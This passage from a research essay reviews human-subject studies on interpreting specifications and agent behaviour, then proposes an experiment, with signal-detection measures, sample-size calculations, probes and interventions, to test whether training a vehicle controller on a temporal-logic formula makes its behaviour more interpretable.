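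A second study tested whether ASQ-IT helps people find a fault. Thirteen graduate students with some knowledge of AI looked for the event that made the simulated car start trying to hit other cars. The trigger was being in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an algorithm had picked as important. All of them first watched two clips and proposed a cause, then used their system to test it. Scores ranged from 0 for an unrelated answer to 3 for an exact one.

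| System | Students | Average score before testing | Average final score | Final answer exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Selected clips | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The students who could ask their own questions improved, while those who could not got worse, partly because three of them abandoned a correct guess they had no way to check. The groups were too small for a firm conclusion and started from different scores. One of the researchers sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have affected how they worked.

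The improvement probably came from being able to look for evidence against an idea. For example, one student suspected that the fault occurred whenever the agent was above another car, and asked for clips of it above a car but in a different lane. Readers of a specification need to do the same when they look for a path that satisfies the formula but loses. However, ASQ-IT searches only recorded drives, so a collision may still be possible even if no clip shows one.

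### How much do the objections matter?

The grid games are artificial. A real operator knows the machine, has some idea of how often its specifications are wrong, and may pay more attention when a mistake could injure someone. These differences could improve performance, but real specifications are also longer, opponents move, and nobody has a one-sentence definition of winning. The Z experiments also suggest that familiar subject matter can lead people to reason from their expectations rather than from the formula.

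A stronger objection is that most participants had very little training. A single session cannot show what a professional might learn in a year, and the Z studies found that experience helps. The LTL studies include many trained people, but they test short formulas and single runs. In the 2023 experiment, only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and even they may never have practised checking a specification by hand. So these experiments do not show that trained specialists would fail at validation. They do count against the claim that formal specifications are interpretable in themselves, when it is made without specifying who can interpret them or after how much practice. Prasad and colleagues have built an online tutor around the known errors, which may eventually help show how far training can correct them.

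Participants also worked without the tools that engineers normally have. In the grid games, software could have done the task, because winning can itself be written as a formula and a program can search for a path that satisfies the specification but loses. The researchers needed a goal this precise to mark the answers. In practice, an engineer who could write down everything that matters would put it in the specification. People are left to judge whatever they failed to write down, which a program cannot check. A program can still help by showing examples, and Hurley and colleagues propose generating paths that only just satisfy the formula, because these are most likely to reveal a gap.

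When a language model writes the formula from a plain-language request, users make fewer of the writing errors that Greenman and colleagues found, but they have to check a formula they didn't write. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats this check as a central difficulty for people without expertise in logic. It has models explain briefly how each part of the formula corresponds to the request, and also discusses drawing formulas as timelines. Such explanations could reveal a missing "always". But the capture-the-flag participants were no more accurate with English text than with symbols, so a clear explanation of each part may not help people see what the whole formula permits.

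The most important limit on this evidence is that participants in the grid games judged specifications, not networks trained on them. They had to consider every path that the formula allows, while a trained network takes only some of those paths and may take others that the formula forbids. Amitai and colleagues did use trained networks, but trained them on ordinary rewards for driving at a suitable speed and avoiding collisions, not on a formula.

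Someone who misjudges a formula might therefore still predict a trained robot's behaviour well. The reader in the first example expected the robot to cross in row 4, and would be right if training produced a robot that always crosses there, even though the formula doesn't guarantee it. But training on the formula gives no reason to expect this route. The winning and losing routes both take 14 steps, so even an extra reward for speed would not favour the safe one.

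## What experiment would show that the trained behaviour is interpretable?

An experiment should train networks with and without the formula, match them on how well they do the task, and test how well the same kind of engineer understands each. This comparison is needed to show that training on the formula makes a network's behaviour easier to understand than training it some other way. Two brief searches of the preprint literature found no such study, though one may exist.

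The nearest study, *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019), describes a network trained with an extra penalty intended to make it easier to explain. People using explanations of this network completed a task in 8.00 steps on average, compared with 11.45 for a normally trained network. So training can change how well people work with a network. However, that penalty targeted the explanations themselves, while a logical loss rewards only behaviour.

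### Matching the networks

For the vehicle in the yard, researchers could train ten networks on recorded driving plus the formula and ten on the recordings alone. They would then keep networks from the two sets that reach the goal about equally often and in about the same time. Without this step, the result could be misleading, because a vehicle that always takes the same wide detour slowly is easy to predict, whatever its training, and a formula can make a network worse at its original task, as it did with the gliding drone's controllers.

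Researchers should not match the main groups on how often they satisfy the formula, because the training is meant to raise that figure. They could also add a third group of networks that never saw the formula but satisfy it as often as the networks trained on it, for example because of a carefully tuned hand-written reward. If engineers predict the behaviour of both groups equally well, then obeying the rule is what makes the vehicle predictable, however it learned to do so.

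*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) avoided the matching problem in a well-known experiment that asked people to predict flat prices in New York with the help of a simple model. The model used either two or eight features of each flat, and people either saw its coefficients or did not. All the versions gave the same predictions for the flats used in the main comparisons, so any difference between groups came from the presentation. Researchers can test the effect of the formula in the same way, by showing people the same network with and without it. This design wouldn't work for testing the effect of the training, because people watching two vehicles that drove identically couldn't find one more predictable than the other.

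### Four groups of engineers

The full design has four groups of engineers. Half of the engineers work with networks trained on the formula and half with networks trained without it. Only some of the engineers in each half see the formula.

Everyone should get the same English description of the task, the same recordings to study and the same amount of time. Otherwise the formula might help only by telling people what the vehicle is for. The formula also has to have the same caption for both kinds of network, such as "the designers want the vehicle to satisfy this", because a caption that mentioned training would be false for half of the readers.

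The table gives some possible results, as invented percentages of correct predictions.

| Trained on it, formula hidden | Trained on it, formula shown | Trained without it, formula hidden | Trained without it, formula shown | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | Neither the training nor the formula helps |
| 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | The training makes behaviour more predictable, but reading the formula adds nothing |
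| 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 | The formula helps equally for both networks |
| 60 | 75 | 60 | 60 | The formula helps only for the network trained on it |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 | The formula misleads people about the other network |
| 60 | 52 | 60 | 52 | The formula distracts people or makes them too trusting |

The formula will quite likely help equally with both networks, since any competent driver avoids obstacles and reaches the goal. That result would support using formulas as documentation, but not training on them, because the engineers could get the same benefit by writing the formula down and training the network as before.

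Advocates need the result in the fourth row. The usual measure is the interaction, the gain from seeing the formula for one network minus the gain for the other, which here is (75 − 60) − (60 − 60) = 15 points. The interaction can mislead when reported alone. In the fifth row it is (60 − 60) − (50 − 60) = 10 points, even though seeing the formula didn't help with either network.

Even the fourth row does not show why the formula helped. Perhaps only the network trained on the formula obeys it, so the formula accurately describes only that network's vehicle. The third set of networks would show whether this is the reason.

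### What the engineers should do

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and tests that replace people with a computed score. It recommends computed scores mainly for kinds of model that people have already been shown to understand. Most of the interpretability scores for formulas were used without first showing that people understand those kinds of formula.

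Four tasks would cover most of what an engineer needs to do with the vehicle:

| Task | Example question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it steer left, steer right or go straight? | Share correct |
| Predict after a change | If the obstacle were 1 metre further left, which path would it take? | Distance between predicted and actual path |
| Spot an unsafe case | From this starting position, will the drive be safe? | Sensitivity (explained below) |
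| Find and repair a fault | When does it brake too late, and what would fix it? | Right condition named; failures removed |

The first is called forward simulation and the second counterfactual simulation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of the second asks people what they would have to change to get a different output, and *Rules or Weights?* (2026) still uses that form. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead showed people a changed input and asked what the model would do with it. Their version is easier to mark, but the original is closer to what a safety reviewer does, because people have to search for the change that matters.

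**Predicting actions.** Hase and Bansal's procedure is a good model for this part. Their participants were 32 students with some training in computing or statistics. The students first saw 16 examples with a network's outputs and predicted its output on new ones. They then saw the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. Four precautions made the results easier to trust:

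- The explained examples were different from the forward-test examples, so an explanation could not give away the answer.
- The first round of predictions showed how well people did without explanations.
- The network was wrong in half of the examples, so people could not score well just by giving the right answer themselves.
- Everyone had to answer every question.

Only two of the five explanation methods had a significant effect, each in a single comparison. LIME, which approximates the network near one input with a weighted sum, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on data about people's incomes. A method that shows the most similar known case raised it by 9.5 points on changed inputs. There were 20 comparisons, several of which shared data, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them.

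The third precaution is especially important for the vehicle because an engineer who knows nothing about the network can still predict many of its actions by assuming that it drives sensibly. The test should therefore include many cases where the vehicle does something odd, such as taking the longer way round. But a test of mostly odd cases would misrepresent a vehicle that rarely behaves oddly, so researchers should also report a score on ordinary drives.

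*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of task with simulated rescue robots. The method copies the robot's policy into a decision tree, takes the rules that led to one action, and has a language model turn them into an explanation. The 29 participants predicted the robot's next action before and after reading an explanation. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of being correct to 80 per cent. These explanations did not differ significantly from ones written by an expert.

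The study also included the same rules written out by a fixed template, without the language model's interpretation. People did far worse with these, and the reported odds suggest they did worse than with no explanation at all. A specification is more like the template's text than the expert's account, so showing people one might also make them do worse.

Participants in that study could not reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. In interviews, some said they liked explanations that did not match the robot's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of some other robot. An experiment on formulas should therefore measure what people can do, and treat their opinion of the formula as a separate question. In a small test in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), however, people were more accurate with the logical rules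 they considered helpful. The rules came from neural driving policies, and people used them to choose between two angles. They did better than random guessing, but that is a low standard, and the paper calls for a more rigorous study.

The experiment could ask people to predict the vehicle's whole path, because the next action may be easy to guess even when the route is not. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), 39 people watched demonstrations of two simulated robots, then drew the paths they expected the robots to take in new surroundings. One robot was a taxi that lost points for driving through mud. The screen showed the mud as yellow squares so that people had to learn the taxi's preferences rather than rely on what they knew about mud. Disguising obstacles would suit the vehicle experiment too, because an engineer who recognises an obstacle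 already expects the vehicle to avoid it.

One group only drew paths, a second also explained its reasoning, and a third corrected wrong paths and explained the errors. Participants took a test immediately, and 30 of them took another 24 to 36 hours later. According to the abstract, explaining and correcting errors improved memory of the robot's behaviour, but none of Narayan's six hypotheses had statistical support. Only eight people remained in one group by the second test, and Narayan estimates that a future study would need 20 to 40 per group. A delayed test is still worth including because engineers have to remember how a machine behaves long after they first learn it.

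Narayan scored a wrong path by its "regret", the number of points the robot would lose by taking it. Regret is more informative than marking a path right or wrong, but for the vehicle it would miss an important kind of error. If passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, an engineer who predicts the wrong side gets a regret of zero but may be standing in the vehicle's way. Measuring the distance between the predicted and actual paths would catch this error.

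**Spotting unsafe cases.** People can get better at predicting a model's output and worse at noticing its mistakes, as happened in the first experiment on flat prices. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But the model added 350,000 dollars for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a small flat with three of them, and they corrected this error less than people who had not seen the coefficients. The difference disappeared when people saw a message that the flat was unusual, or when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra detail had overloaded the people who saw the coefficients.

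A formula could have the same effect, so the vehicle test needs two kinds of unsafe drive: one in which the vehicle breaks the formula by coming within 2 metres of the obstacle, and one in which it satisfies the formula but then hits the fence behind the goal. The formula might draw engineers' attention to the first danger and away from the second. Each engineer should also see equal numbers of safe and unsafe drives for either kind of network. If the network trained on the formula rarely fails, the researchers can plant the same faults in both kinds of network.

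Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people without expertise in AI why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The researchers had changed its surroundings, for instance by moving something it needed. All the participants watched the same failures and saw four snapshots. One group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. Participants answered by picking one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

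| What the researchers changed | Correct without pictures, per cent | Correct with pictures, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the task didn't need | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Moved a needed object | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Blocked the way to a needed object | 27.3 | 62.2 |
| Removed a needed object | 42.4 | 83.8 |

The pictures made a large difference in every case and did not slow people down. However, people could often find the answer by comparing the two images, so the result doesn't show that they could predict the robot's next failure. The robots were also unusually fragile because the researchers had deliberately trained them in surroundings that never changed.

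For the vehicle, the fault should be inside the network. The researchers could retrain both kinds of network so that they brake too late whenever the obstacle is on the left and the goal is behind it. Engineers would have to identify this condition and propose a repair. The researchers would then make the repair and test it from several hundred new starting positions, because a repair that removes the failures on the left may cause others on the right. Every engineer should be able to add a clause to the formula and retrain, whichever kind of network they have. Otherwise, some engineers might do better because they have a convenient tool for changing their network, rather than because they understand it.

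### Separating judgement from a habit of saying "valid"

A simple percentage of correct answers mixes the affirmation bias found in the capture-the-flag experiment with the ability to tell valid from invalid. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates them. Its measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of valid cases called valid) − z(share of invalid cases called valid)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. z is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.67 for 75 per cent and 0.25 for 60 per cent. Someone who calls 75 per cent of valid cases and 60 per cent of invalid cases valid has a d′ of 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two apart.

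The next table compares this reader with three others.

| Valid cases called valid, per cent | Invalid cases called valid, per cent | d′ | Correct if half are valid, per cent | Correct if three quarters are valid, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 60 | 0.42 | 57.5 | 66 |
| 90 | 80 | 0.44 | 55 | 72.5 |
| 58 | 42 | 0.40 | 58 | 58 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 75 |

The first three readers are about equally good at telling valid test cases from invalid ones. But if most of the cases are valid, the reader who approves everything scores highest.

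The same arithmetic applies to judging whether a drive is safe. Suppose engineers without the formula call 60 per cent of safe drives and 45 per cent of unsafe ones safe, while engineers with the formula call 75 per cent of safe drives and 60 per cent of unsafe ones safe. A paper that reported only the safe drives would show a gain of 15 points. But d′, which measures how well the engineers distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones, is only slightly higher with the formula, at 0.42 instead of 0.38, and the engineers who have it approve a third more of the unsafe drives.

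If someone approves all or none of the cases of one kind, d′ has no finite value because z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of cases, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95 per cent. With so few questions per person, individual values of d′ are rough, so researchers should base their conclusions on group averages.

### How many people and how many networks?

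For a comparison between two groups, a standard approximation for the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain. Scores in the second grid-game experiment had a standard deviation of about 15 points. With that spread, detecting a gain of 10 points requires about 36 people per group, and detecting a gain of 5 points requires about 141.

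The interaction takes more people to measure because it combines the random errors of four groups:

| Effect to detect, in points | People per group, comparing two groups | People per group, interaction | Total for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| 10 | 36 | 71 | 284 |
| 5 | 141 | 282 | 1,128 |

A study with about 15 people per group, as in the grid-game experiment and at the start of Narayan's, will usually detect only gains of around 15 points or more. The standard deviation in the experiment by Siu and colleagues was 20 points. With that much variation, even a simple comparison needs about 63 people per group to detect a 10-point difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 250 people per group, but recruited them from the public online. Finding 284 engineers who can read temporal logic would be much harder.

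Testing each engineer twice would reduce the number of engineers needed. If people's scores with and without the formula correlate at 0.5, about 20 people are enough to detect a 10-point gain from seeing it. The test without the formula has to come first, because people can't forget the formula once they have read it. Scores may also improve with practice, so some engineers should take the test twice without seeing the formula.

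Each group should also see several independently trained networks. If every engineer studies the same two networks, a difference between those networks may come from their random seeds rather than from the formula, however many engineers take part. The analysis should allow for differences between networks as well as between people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which allows for some people scoring consistently high or low and can treat networks in the same way.

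### Tests without people

Some tests need no engineers, so researchers can run them first and on more networks. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes training a program to do the same task as human participants, with the same information. In three tasks, the program did well with explanations that helped people and worse with ones that did not. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares how well a program can predict events, such as a left turn within five seconds, for different kinds of agent. For agents that plan ahead, their plans were more useful for prediction than other internal information.

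Researchers could train one program to predict the vehicle trained on the formula, using recordings of its drives, and another to predict the vehicle trained without it. If neither vehicle is easier to predict after thousands of drives, an engineer probably would not find one easier to predict after twenty. But a vehicle that is easier for a program to predict may not be easier for an engineer, because a program can use patterns that no person would notice.

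Probes test whether a network represents the quantities in its formula. A probe is a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the hidden units, trained to output a quantity such as the margin d − 2. A probe would find the distance d even in the earlier example network whose units output d + v and d − v, where a search for single units would miss it.

A successful probe means little without a comparison, because the network receives the positions of the vehicle and the obstacle, and a probe may be able to recover the distance even if the network's weights are random. The researchers should train the same probe on a network trained without the formula and on an untrained one. All the networks should process the same inputs, since each vehicle would otherwise visit different parts of the yard. The test inputs also need to be balanced. If the vehicle is more than 2 metres from the obstacle 97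 per cent of the time, a probe for "d > 2" that always answers yes is 97 per cent accurate.

Interventions test whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose moving the obstacle from 4 metres away to 2.5 changes the steering from 2 to 18 degrees. The researchers put the obstacle back at 4 metres and change the hidden units so that the probe reads 2.5. If the steering goes to 15 degrees, the change reproduces 13 of the 16 degrees, or 81 per cent of the real effect. If it goes to 5 degrees, the change reproduces only 19 per cent, and the network must get most of its information about distance in some other way. An equally large change to the hidden units in a random direction should have very little effect, and changing the encoded distance should not make the network act as if the goal had moved.

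If the figure is 81 per cent for networks trained on the formula and 19 per cent for networks trained without it, the training has organised the computation around the formula's terms. If it is 81 per cent for both, driving itself requires a representation of distance, and the result is not due to the formula.

**Recovering the formula** is the remaining test. A mining program without access to the training formula looks for a formula in new drives, which begin from starting positions not used in training. The researchers then count how often it returns the training formula for each kind of network. With ten networks of each kind, 9 recoveries against 3 would be a statistically significant difference, but 8 against 3 would not.

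The program could also compare the two kinds of network directly, as *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* does with desirable and undesirable strategies. If the formula that best separates the two kinds of vehicle is close to the training formula, the training probably caused the difference. If no short formula separates them, the training may have changed little.

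None of these tests can replace the engineers. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) warns that it is difficult to claim that an explanation is intelligible without testing it on people. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people maps of the pixels that mattered to an image classifier and asked whether the classifier's label was right. Three common automatic scores for such maps poorly predicted how well people did.

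### Results that would refute the claim

A small study that finds no significant difference would not refute the claim that training on this formula makes the vehicle more predictable. Suppose the engineers score 1 point higher when predicting the network trained on the formula than when predicting the other network. With 15 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −10 to 12 points, so the training might still help a lot. With 141 per group, it runs from −2.5 to 4.5. If the researchers had said beforehand that a gain of less than 5 points would be of no practical use, the second result would count against the claim. The result would have to hold both with the formula hidden from the engineers and with it shown.

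If the formula helps equally for both kinds of network, and the interval for the interaction excludes any useful difference, then training on the formula is not the reason people understand the behaviour. The same is true if the formula helps just as much for networks that learned to satisfy it from an ordinary reward.

In a safety review, detecting unsafe drives should matter more than predicting the vehicle's behaviour. If engineers who see the formula predict better but have a lower d′ for unsafe drives, nobody should recommend the formula as an aid to approving the vehicle. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected that seeing a model would help people catch its mistakes, but they found the opposite. They could report this without reinterpreting their experiment because they had preregistered their hypotheses and left the direction of this one open.

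The claim about internal computation should be judged separately. It fails for these networks if probes and interventions work equally well on those trained with and without the formula, even if engineers predict the behaviour of one kind of vehicle much better.
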